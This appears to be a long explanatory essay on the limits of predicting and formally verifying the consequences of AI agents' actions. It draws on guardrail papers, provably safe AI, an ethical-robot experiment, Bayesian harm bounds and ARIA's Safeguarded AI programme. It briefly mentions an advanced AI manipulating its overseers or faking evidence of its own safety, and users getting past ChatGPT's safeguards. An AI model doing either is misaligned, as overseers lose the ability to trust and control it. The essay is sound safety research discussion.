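# Can a system that predicts the consequences of AI agents' actions ever be complete? The limits of formal methods for predicting real-world harm

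## What a consequence-prediction pipeline is and what it would mean for one to be complete

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, steering a robot or placing orders with a supplier. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so several groups of researchers have proposed predicting what each action would cause before it takes effect. A consequence-prediction pipeline is a chain of steps that takes a proposed action, predicts its outcomes, identifies the harmful ones, and permits or blocks the action. The name is a description rather than an established term. People who build or study such systems use terms such as "consequence engine", "predictive guardrail" and "prediction-to-action pipeline".

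### The steps of the pipeline

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In its motivating example, an agent gets some code running by changing the machine's own copy of the programming language Python. Other parts of the system that depended on the old version then break, and the repair may mean reinstalling everything. A check limited to what was on the screen when the agent made the change would find nothing wrong with it.

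In *SafePred*, the agent proposes one or more candidate actions, which the guard holds back. The system then estimates the current state as a compact description of the screen, together with the task, the agent's plan and its latest few moves. From this, a language model predicts in prose how each candidate would affect the screen immediately and the task later on. Chen and colleagues decided against simulating the future move by move, which they consider unreliable when the environment keeps changing or an attacker interferes with it. To judge harm, the same language model compares the predicted outcomes with a list of written policies and identifies those the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a single risk score *r*, and the guard lets an action go ahead if *r* ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold. If no candidate passes, the guard sends back an explanation and the agent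 has to propose something else, until it runs out of attempts.

An error at any step carries over into later steps. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, much like these but ending with feedback. It describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's model predicts a clear path, its planner picks that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

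The final step, which turns a prediction into a permission or a refusal, can also fail by itself. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had no predictor, agents that could choose to consult one, and agents that a predictor could block. When consulting it was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never used the predictor in the household tasks. Blocking did more, but its effect varied. In digital workflows, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score for following the safety rules from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100, while in household tasks the same model's rate of confirmed safe success fell from 23.0% to 22.4%. Averaged over the models, blocking also increased the text they had to process in digital workflows about sixfold. Chen and colleagues had reported safety above 97.6% for their own guard on different benchmarks. The two results therefore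 do not contradict each other, but the later one is a reason not to treat the earlier one as typical.

In *SafePred*, one language model does both the predicting and most of the judging, and nobody can prove much about a language model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want quantitative guarantees, so they separate the work into three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions change the world. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that checks an action, or a whole system, against the specification and produces a certificate. The certificate holds relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong about the world, the proof is still correct for the model but may not hold in the real world.

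### What causal, probabilistic and game-theoretic models add

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI agent to buy medicines. The agent proposes an unusually large order of one drug, and the pipeline predicts that the order would cut the chance of a shortage next quarter from 8% to 1%. Where could these figures come from?

One source is a structural causal model, a set of equations that say how each variable depends on its causes. In the hospital's case, the stock depends on the size of the order and how much of it the supplier delivers, and a shortage occurs when patients need more than is in stock. The equations don't determine demand or delivery trouble, so the modeller assigns a probability to each of their possible values. To compute the effect of an action, the modeller replaces the equation that normally sets the order size with the chosen size, leaves the other equations unchanged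 and calculates the result. The usual notation is P(shortage | do(large order)) = 0.01, where "do" marks an intervention.

Using the causal model differs from looking up what happened after large orders in the past. Suppose the hospital's records show a shortage in 15% of the quarters with a large order, because its buyers order heavily when they already fear one. A predictor trained on that correlation would recommend against the purchase. The causal model can also be used to answer counterfactual questions, about what would have happened in the same case had the agent acted differently. For example, if the hospital placed its usual order and ran out, the model can give the probability that the large order would have prevented the shortage. If a bigger order never causes a shortage that a smaller one would have avoided, then of the 8 quarters in 100 in which the usual order falls short,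 the large order also falls short in 1 and suffices in 7, so the probability is 7/8, or 87.5%.

All of this assumes that the equations are correct. A probability distribution over theories represents uncertainty about the equations themselves. Suppose the hospital has two theories about its supplier. If the supplier is reliable, the chance of a shortage after a large order is 0.5%; if it is fragile, the chance is 5.5%. The hospital gives the reliable theory a weight of 0.9 and the fragile one 0.1, and the weighted average is the 1% in the prediction. Then a delivery arrives late, which has a probability of 5% under the reliable theory and 45% under the fragile one. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of a late delivery under that theory, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Here 0.9 × 0.05 and 0.1 × 0.45 both equal 0.045, so each theory now has a weight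 of 0.5, and the predicted chance of a shortage rises from 1% to 3%.

A theory that starts with a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, since zero times anything is zero. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses weighted theories to bound the probability of harm, and so requires the true theory to have some weight from the beginning. The assumption that the true theory is among those the predictor considers is called realizability. If the supplier is about to go bankrupt and neither of the hospital's theories allows for bankruptcy, updating will never add that possibility.

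The example also shows that a fixed limit on predicted harm can block the safer of two options unless the pipeline also predicts what happens when it refuses. If the pipeline blocks any order with a shortage risk above 2%, it allows the large order before the late delivery but blocks it afterward. The hospital is then left with its usual order, for which the risk was 8% before the late delivery and is presumably higher now.

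The third kind of model is a game, in which other parties also make choices. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) argues that a world model with a veto over an AI's outputs has to cover the human social world as well as the physical one, because much of the unforeseen harm would occur in the social world. In the hospital's case, the social world includes a neighbouring hospital with the same supplier, which has a limited amount of the drug. The table gives the chance of a shortage, first for the hospital and then for its neighbour.

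| | Neighbour places usual order | Neighbour places large order |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital places usual order | 8%, 8% | 20%, 1% |
| Hospital places large order | 1%, 20% | 12%, 12% |

The predicted fall from 8% to 1% comes from the left-hand column, which assumes that the neighbour does nothing. But each hospital lowers its own risk by ordering more, whatever the other does (from 8% to 1%, or from 20% to 12%). Both placing large orders is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its choice alone. Both hospitals end at 12%, worse than the 8% they would face if neither had ordered more. The causal model's arithmetic was correct, but it treated the neighbour's behaviour as fixed when the neighbour reacts to what the first hospital does.

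### A robot that simulated its next moves

Engineers built a small version of the pipeline more than ten years before *SafePred*. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a wheeled robot a "consequence engine" that simulated the robot, its surroundings and anyone else moving in them. The engine ran alongside the robot's ordinary controller. An article on the robotics website Robohub describes the engine as a governor that inhibits bad actions and leaves the controller to choose among the others.

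In the thought experiment behind the design, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each move the robot could make and scores the danger to the robot and to the human, with 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for a fall. Standing still or turning left scores 0 for the robot and 10 for the human. Going straight scores 10 for both. Turning right makes the two collide, which scores 4 for both. If the human is equally safe under every move, the selection rule has the robot take a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, the robot takes the move least dangerous to the human. In this case it turns right and collides with the human.

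In the tests, a second small robot that could not sense the hole played the human, and the hole was a virtual square of 60 by 60 cm in a small arena. Twice a second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds. The simulator ran at about 600 times real speed, so it could cover about 300 seconds in each half-second, enough to test about 30 candidate moves. It modelled the other robot as moving in a straight line at its current speed. That was never quite true, but the engine reran the simulation every half-second, and the error shrank as the two robots came closer. With one proxy human to protect, the robot intercepted it in every run.

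With two to save, the results were much worse. In the 33 runs Winfield (2014) describes in his blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. There was time to save one, but the robot would start towards the first, detect the danger to the second, turn round, and arrive too late for either. Winfield calls this dithering. He and his colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule but chose not to, because they thought such a rule was a matter for ethicists.

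The engine's model could represent either proxy in the hole, and the engine detected both dangers. But each simulation followed one move for ten seconds, whereas the real robot might abandon that move half a second later. On this reading, the model left out the robot's own changes of course, which were how the harm came about. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version for humanoid robots that sampled some of the options, where the original had tried them all. The engines still relied on simplifying assumptions about how people move and where they are going.

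Experiments like the 2014 tests cannot show that the engine always chooses as intended. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt it as a program that could be checked with a model checker, which is software that examines every possible run of a system. This requires a finite number of states, so they modelled the arena as a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At every turn, each of the two humans had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal, and that whenever it detects a human in danger and has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because one sometimes does when the hole lies between the robot and that human. The proofs apply to a physical robot only to the extent that the grid accurately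 represents the real arena, which a model checker cannot establish.

### Four meanings of "complete"

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be "complete" in the sense of modeling everything, because the right level of detail depends on the specification and the use. However, their definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the model to include all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification. That is still a very large demand, and "complete" can refer to several different parts of it.

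The most basic sense of completeness is coverage, which means that every real harmful outcome is in the outcome space, the set of outcomes the model can represent. The hospital's causal model lacks coverage because its only harm variable is a shortage at this hospital. The neighbour's 20% appears nowhere in the model, and refining the probabilities won't add it. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that a planner may report no violations in its model and still be unsafe if the model omits the harmful event. From here on, "complete" means complete in coverage unless stated otherwise.

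A model can have a variable for a harm but lack some of the paths that lead to it. Suppose the large order overfills the hospital's cold store, the cooling fails and the entire stock spoils. The model represents the resulting shortage but not the path through the cold store, so the 1% is too low. Paths that run through several actions are especially easy to miss. In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor with a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where they carried out each proposed action and checked the result. This is about as good as single-step prediction can get, yet Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 84.7, against 85.1 with the ordinary predictor, and violations still occurred later in the task.

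In another sense, a model is complete if it contains reality, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation, and it may also allow things that can't happen. The hospital could assume that the usable stock after a large order lies anywhere between nothing and the full amount. That range includes the result of the cold-store failure, although nobody thought of cold stores, so a model can contain reality without listing the paths. This model lacks coverage, though, because it has no variable for the neighbour's shortage. A model with a variable for every harm at every hospital has coverage, but it doesn't contain reality if it assumes that suppliers deliver at least half of each order and one day a supplier delivers none. Allowing more possibilities makes it harder to rule out harm. If the stock can be zero after any order, the pipeline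 can never rule out a shortage.

In a fourth sense, used by logicians, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement of the relevant kind. For the pipeline, this means that the verifier can prove every true safety statement about the model. This is possible on the five-by-five grid because, given enough time and memory, an exhaustive search can settle any question about a finite model that can be expressed in the checker's language. Yet the grid has none of the other three properties with respect to a real street. Conversely, a model might represent every harm and every path and contain reality throughout, but be so large that the verifier fails to find proofs of some true safety statements.

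Completeness in this last sense is easy to confuse with soundness. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true of the model. A sound verifier may certify very little, and one that blocks every action is still sound. Zhao and colleagues unintentionally produced a similar result when they deliberately reversed the content of the predictions. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose to 90.1, above its score with unreversed predictions, while its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. The main reason is probably that an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

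For safety, soundness matters more than completeness. If the pipeline blocks whatever it cannot certify, a verifier that misses some proofs will block some useful orders, though refusing an order may also harm patients. An unsound verifier lets through orders that are harmful even according to the model. Even a sound verifier protects actual patients only if the model's possible outcomes include what really happens, and only from harms for which the model has a variable.

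Two of the views that follow favour formal prediction, either by proving safety against a deliberately cautious world model or by bounding the risk of harm by weighing many theories of the world at once. The opposing views are that complete prediction is impossible in principle and that the real world is too hard to model accurately. They disagree about whether a model can cover outcomes that nobody foresaw, whether anyone can define harm formally, and whether the behaviour of other agents is predictable.

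## The case for proving safety against a cautious world model

Testing can show that an AI system is dangerous, but passing every test doesn't rule out failures in cases the testers didn't try. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) explains that an evaluation gives a model a finite set of questions and estimates how often its answers are unsafe. He would prefer a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p%, whichever of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions is the real one. A proof can cover all of these conditions without testing each one, just as a geometer can prove a fact about every triangle without measuring any.

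### Why supporters want proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of an AI more intelligent than people. Such an AI might manipulate its overseers or manufacture evidence that it is safe, but it could not prove something false, however intelligent it was. Proofs are also far easier to check than to find. A program that checks any proof in MetaMath, a large library of formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore leave the search for proofs to an AI they don't trust, provided that the AI doesn't help write the checker.

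Tegmark and Omohundro want machines to require these proofs before acting. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. If the design software, the DNA synthesiser and the drones all needed a proof of safety to operate, the terrorists would have to get past each of these checks. This would take "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that runs only such code.

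They also argue that a system with no safety proof must have a flaw. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. If a safety property has no proof, then some structure satisfies the axioms but violates the property, and a malicious AI may find the way to violate it. This argument is persuasive for a computer chip, because axioms can fully describe every state of the chip. It is less persuasive for a hospital that uses an AI agent to buy medicines. If the axioms do not limit how many patients will need a drug, the structure with a shortage may be a town of a million patients, which satisfies the axioms but is not the town the hospital serves. In that case, the missing proof shows only that the axioms are too weak.

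Still, the argument captures the attitude behind a cautious world model, which is to treat as possible whatever nobody has ruled out.

### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues turn this attitude into a definition. A guaranteed safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, on three conditions:

1. The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by deliberating together.
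2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

The guarantee may be a proof that a violation never happens in the model, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing time.

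The third condition matters most. Under it, the model should always cover the relevant effects, and "if feasible" applies only to the over-approximation. The specification determines which effects are relevant, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues can also say that the model need not be "complete". If the specification requires only that one hospital not run out of one drug next week, the model can leave out the neighbouring hospital's patients and even most of what happens in the first hospital. But such a short specification excludes harms such as a shortage at the neighbouring hospital. A guarantee that covers all serious harm needs a broad specification, and the third condition then requires a model of nearly everything.

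Over-approximation is meant to make that demand manageable. A modeller who can't list every cause of a late delivery may still be able to say how late it could be.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Level | World model | Example for the hospital |
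|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design | An agent trained on past purchases |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts next week's stock |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test by checking whether it takes specific human-made models seriously enough | A system that generates many models of the supply chain, including ones like the pharmacists' own |
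| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities that human experts have fully audited | Equations for demand and delivery that pharmacists have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A model of how fast the cold store warms up when the power fails |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the agent's software never orders more than 500 doses |

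Level 5 ranks highest, even though it has no more of a world model than Level 0, because a guarantee that holds in every possible world cannot fail through a mistake about the real one. But such guarantees cover very little. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, it can prove that no order exceeds 500 doses, but not that 500 doses are enough.

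Level 4 depends on a sound abstraction, a simplified model that never rules out anything the detailed system can do. Suppose the hospital's computer describes its stock only as "empty" (no doses), "low" (1 to 119) or "enough" (120 or more). In a week without a delivery, patients use between 80 and 120 doses. A hospital that starts with 300 doses will still have "enough" at the end of the week. One that starts with 130 will be "low", and one that starts with exactly 120 may be "empty". To be sound, the simplified model must allow all three results whenever the stock is "enough". It will sometimes raise a false alarm, such as a warning that the hospital with 300 doses could run out within a week. If the modeller removed "empty" to stop the false alarms, the model would miss the real risk that the hospital with 120 doses runs out.

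Showing that a model is sound with respect to the laws of physics is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to take an immense amount of computation, and suggest combining approximate models in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and the molecules as made of atoms. The central difficulty, which Tegmark and Omohundro list as an unsolved problem, is limiting the error that arises from treating a physical device as a computation. This matters in practice because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

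The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), also doubts such proofs, because the next revision of physics might make them irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer that current theories appear to be accurate for the conditions in which today's AI systems operate, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They also raise a more serious limitation. Even with perfect physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is toxic to people without detailed facts about human cells, which have to come from observation. The hospital faces the same limitation, since it most needs to know how many people will fall ill.

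Different parts of the system can be modelled at different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest strong models for engineered parts, such as sensors, and weaker ones for interactions with people, but a claim about patients will then depend on the weaker models.

### What caution costs

Suppose the hospital starts the week with no stock of a drug and its patients will need between 80 and 120 doses. If the supplier always delivers in full, an order of 130 doses is provably enough, because demand can't exceed 120. The proof doesn't depend on how likely each level of demand is.

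If the supplier sometimes delivers only part of an order, and *f* is the smallest fraction that can arrive, the hospital has to order at least 120/*f* doses. The last column of the table shows how many doses could be left over if the whole order arrives and demand is only 80.

| Smallest delivery the model allows | Smallest order that is provably enough | Most doses left over |
|---|---|---|
| The full order | 120 | 40 |
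| Half the order | 240 | 160 |
| A tenth of the order | 1,200 | 1,120 |
| Nothing | No order is enough | – |

Each row allows everything the row above it allows and more, so it is less likely to leave out what really happens, but the proof becomes less useful. By the third row, the hospital is buying at least ten times what it could need, and most of the drug may expire. The model in the last row is the most realistic of the four, since deliveries do sometimes fail, but it leaves the verifier unable to approve any order. This result is mathematically correct, because no order can prevent a shortage when there is no stock and no delivery.

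The hospital can avoid the result in the last row by keeping 120 doses in reserve instead of changing the model. One failed delivery is then provably harmless, though two in a row are not. Engineers often make a cautious model usable this way, by adding a margin or a backup until the worst case is tolerable.

The hospital could also use probabilities where it has good evidence for them. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model gives, for each state and action, a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. This covers both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. The hospital might say that a delivery fails at most 1% of the time and that demand lies anywhere from 80 to 120, without saying which values are likelier. An order of 130 then has at most a 1% chance of ending in a shortage, whatever the demand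 within that range. The answer is useful again, but it now depends on the 1% figure being right.

The wording of the specification also matters. In an example from Dalrymple, the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be less than 1 in 10,000. For the hospital with no stock, doing nothing guarantees a shortage, so every order meets this specification, even an order for a single dose. With the same model, changing the specification changes the result from certifying no orders to certifying all of them, which is one reason why the formal definition of harm is a problem in its own right.

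People are the hardest part of the world to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle them with nondeterminism. A nondeterministic model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities. The verifier has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set, so nobody has to predict which one a person will choose. They expect that no model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and this one gives up precision to stay readable.

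In the earlier example, the hospital shared a supplier with a neighbour. After placing a large order, the hospital had a 1% risk of a shortage if the neighbour placed its usual order and a 12% risk if the neighbour also placed a large one. A verifier that treats the neighbour as nondeterministic uses the 12%. If the acceptable risk is 15%, it approves the large order without forecasting what the neighbour will do. If the acceptable risk is 10%, it refuses. A model that gave the neighbour a 20% chance of placing a large order would put the risk at 3.2% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12%) and approve the order under either limit, but that approval would depend on the 20% estimate.

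The nondeterministic model also has a weakness, because its guarantee no longer applies if the neighbour does something outside the set, such as buying everything the supplier has. A modeller could protect against this by including every physically possible action for each person, but that brings back the problem in the last row of the table. For example, a car that must be safe whatever nearby pedestrians do can hardly move on a crowded street.

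The trade-off between coverage and usefulness is more severe for some problems than for others. A programmer can assume an attacker might send a login system any message and still prove that nobody gets in without the right credentials. The proof doesn't make the system any less useful to legitimate users. Extreme caution is practical here because the program can reject a bad message, whereas a hospital can't reject a failed delivery. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with problems like the login system.

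### The chance that the model is wrong

Even a cautious model may not allow for everything that can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple calculation. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe in the model for *n* steps, and the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step. Then the chance that the model is right at every step, and hence that the system satisfies the specification in the real world, is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

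A model that is right 999 times out of 1,000 (ε = 0.001) would be very good by most standards, but over 1,000 steps it supports a guarantee of only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising the guarantee to about 99.9% requires ε = 0.000001.

The 37% is a minimum, and the real chance of safety may be much higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If demand reaches 125 doses, the hospital's model is wrong, but an order of 130 is still enough. The formula also requires that the chance of an error at each step be at most ε *given that none has occurred so far*. If every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, equally likely to fall on any step, the overall chance of an error at each step is still 0.001, but the model goes wrong in every run.

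A thousand steps take about 19 years for a hospital that orders once a week, but a little over eight minutes for a robot that chooses a move twice a second, like the one Winfield and his colleagues built. Even with ε at one in a million, the robot's guarantee falls to about 84% after a day and below 1% after a month. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. Each guarantee then covers fewer steps, but thirty one-day guarantees of 84% still multiply to less than 1%. Verifying again helps only if people use the interval to improve the model or learn that it still fits.

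Everything therefore depends on ε, and it is hard to see where a figure like one in a million would come from. One possible source is experience. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. This is fairly weak evidence, because a car that failed exactly once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a clean record. To be 95% confident that ε is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million steps without an error. The robot could complete them in 17 days, while the hospital would need more than 57,000 years.

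The phrase "under the same conditions" is a bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars, so the old record would no longer apply. They say people should assume that conditions will change, because powerful AI will itself create new situations. That is their main reason for preferring a world model to testing. But if ε comes from testing the world model, the guarantee still depends on conditions staying the same, which is the assumption it was supposed to replace.

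The alternatives to testing aren't much better at present. A calculation from physics would need the limits on approximation error that Tegmark and Omohundro list as unsolved, and it wouldn't cover suppliers or patients. Experts can audit a model for mistakes, but finding none doesn't show that the remaining chance of error is one in a million rather than one in a thousand. The modeller can make ε smaller by widening the model, for instance by allowing demand of up to 200 doses, but this requires larger orders. The guarantee improves, but the modeller still doesn't know what ε is.

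So the formula is most useful for working backwards from a target. Someone who wants 99% assurance over 1,000 steps can calculate that ε must be no more than about 1 in 100,000, and then ask whether anybody has grounds to claim an ε that low. Somebody may have them for engineered components with long records in stable conditions, but it seems very unlikely that anybody does for a hospital's dealings with its suppliers.

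### Is the world too complex?

Critics who doubt that anyone can model the real world accurately enough would call these difficulties fatal. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a strong form of this objection, that the world is too complex, perhaps because of chaotic dynamics, to model adequately even in principle. They give three replies.

Proponents argue first that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee, as in their (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation. This is a good answer to the objection that formal guarantees have to be overconfident, since a hospital that reports "at least 37%" has not misled anyone. But it doesn't show that the guarantees will be strong enough to use, and it works only for uncertainty that somebody has put into the model. If nobody considers that the supplier might go bankrupt, nobody will increase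 ε to allow for it.

In their next reply, Dalrymple and colleagues point to the most worrying scenarios for advanced AI, in which an AI makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. They reason that if AI can be powerful enough to do this, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. The argument has some merit, because an AI can't reliably steer a world it can't anticipate. A critic who thinks the world is hopelessly unpredictable should therefore also worry less about elaborate AI plots.

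However, an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can choose one that avoids whatever is hard to predict. A verifier has to rule out every harmful course of events, including those that are hard to predict. The attacker can also watch what happens and adjust, which takes much less foresight than guaranteeing safety in advance. A lot of harm also happens without any plan to cause it. In *SafePred*, an agent broke its own computer by changing the installed version of Python when it was only trying to get some code to run.

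Even if a dangerous AI had an adequate model, people might not be able to use it, because it could be spread through the AI's neural network in a form that no one can audit. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI tools will translate such knowledge into readable code. They acknowledge, however, that an AI may need general human-level intelligence to translate its own knowledge, and some researchers think it will be too late once AI reaches that level. They put more hope in a second AI that would examine the first one's network from outside. The reply therefore gives a reason to think that adequate models of some things are possible, but it doesn't show that anyone can have a readable model of all serious harms before it is needed.

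Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the objection would count against every approach to AI safety, because every approach relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong. Writing down a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either.

The first part of this is right, and it is probably the best of the three replies. When the hospital writes "demand is between 80 and 120", a pharmacist can object that last winter it was 140. Nobody can check an assumption implicit in a neural network's training data that way. But some strategies require fewer assumptions than others. A hospital that lets its agent draft orders for a pharmacist to approve has to assume that the pharmacist is competent and attentive, but it doesn't need a list of everything that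 could go wrong with deliveries. The second part of the argument depends on the word "ensure". Those who rely on testing, human approval or limited access usually claim to reduce risk, not exclude it, so the impossibility of a guarantee is a weaker objection to them than to those who promise one.

Together, the replies support the modest claim that explicit, cautious models are worth building and that any guarantees based on them should reflect how reliable the models are. They do not show that such models can satisfy the third condition for an AI that acts freely in society.

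### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. Dalrymple designed it, and in his 2024 thesis he planned to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. One part of the programme would produce the language for world models, specifications and proofs. A second would train AI systems to write them, and a third would apply the results to problems such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

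Dalrymple wanted the early applications to be "known in principle", meaning that scientists already broadly agreed on how the system worked and could measure it. They also had to be "predictable in principle", which excluded systems where tiny differences at the start make predictions unreliable. Success would therefore have shown that guarantees are possible in well-understood systems with many interacting parts, but it would have provided little evidence about politics, markets or human relationships.

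The thesis also had a political aim. Dalrymple used a simplified game to calculate that rival developers might all agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. This agreement would be an equilibrium only if the approach could make the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and, in the meantime, deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

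In November 2025, ARIA abandoned its search for a team to do the second part, the specialised machine learning. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear by default, so it made less sense to pay a team to develop them. He also said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

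Early in 2026, ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, and moved the emphasis to cybersecurity. ARIA explained that rapid AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The original plan was to show that people could use AI through a much safer channel than a general-purpose chat service, which matters less if anyone can get dangerous AI anyway. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over from Dalrymple as its director.

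The revised thesis of May 2026 confirmed the new direction. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives two reasons for the changes. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to modelling and verification tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

Neither reason was that world modelling had failed, and ARIA is spending more on the modelling tools than it first intended. But the changes postponed the most informative test, which was whether a guarantee could hold in a physical setting with suppliers, customers and weather. The programme now starts with software, where a cautious model has the fewest drawbacks. There is already good evidence that proof works for software. In an earlier American military programme, formally verified components withstood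 sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann still plans physical applications once the tools are more mature. One of ARIA's existing teams has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works. In mid-2026 that team was still building and testing systems with industrial partners.

In climate science, epidemiology and economics, where the causes themselves are uncertain, Ammann now suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency, a more modest goal than guaranteed correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic doesn't contradict itself or its makers' stated assumptions, but the epidemic may still take a course that the model rules out.

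Ammann also observes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. In the hospital example, the proof that 130 doses are enough is one line of arithmetic that anyone can check. Patients could still be harmed if the assumed demand range of 80 to 120 is wrong or the supplier doesn't deliver in full. Ammann wants people to audit such assumptions with AI tools that look for counterexamples and hidden premises, and wants the system to check during operation that its observations still fit the model. She acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. A proof-checker can catch a false proof from an untrustworthy AI, but it can't detect that the AI has proposed a plausible demand range that leaves out the bad winter.

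## The case for bounding harm with many weighted theories of the world

If a hospital assumes that demand is between 80 and 120, its whole proof depends on one description of the world. It could instead keep several theories of demand, including one with a bad winter, and weight each one according to the evidence. Bengio and colleagues developed this approach in a 2024 paper on a Bayesian oracle and published it at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They ask how high the probability of harm could be under the true theory, without trying to identify that theory.

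Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. An equal vote works if the majority agrees with that member. If the correct member is in the minority, the committee may approve something harmful. It can prevent this by adopting the most worried member's prediction of harm, because the correct prediction can't be higher. In practice, some theories are far more plausible than others, and a committee that always deferred to its most worried member would let one person with an implausible theory block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore judge an action by a theory that is cautious but still plausible.

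Suppose the evidence has left the hospital with three theories about a large order.

| Theory | Current weight | Predicted chance of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The weighted average is the sum of the last column, 0.0114, or 1.14%. A pipeline that blocks anything above 2% would therefore approve the order, even though the chance of harm is 60% if C is true. C also has the largest product of weight and harm, so it is the cautious but plausible theory here.

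### The result for independent data

In the simpler of the two settings that Bengio and colleagues study, every observation is an independent draw from the same unchanging process, like repeated rolls of one die. They show that the true theory eventually has more weight than any other theory, and that this remains so. From then on, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance predicted by the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. That theory has no more weight than the true one, so its product can be the largest only if it predicts at least as high a chance of harm.

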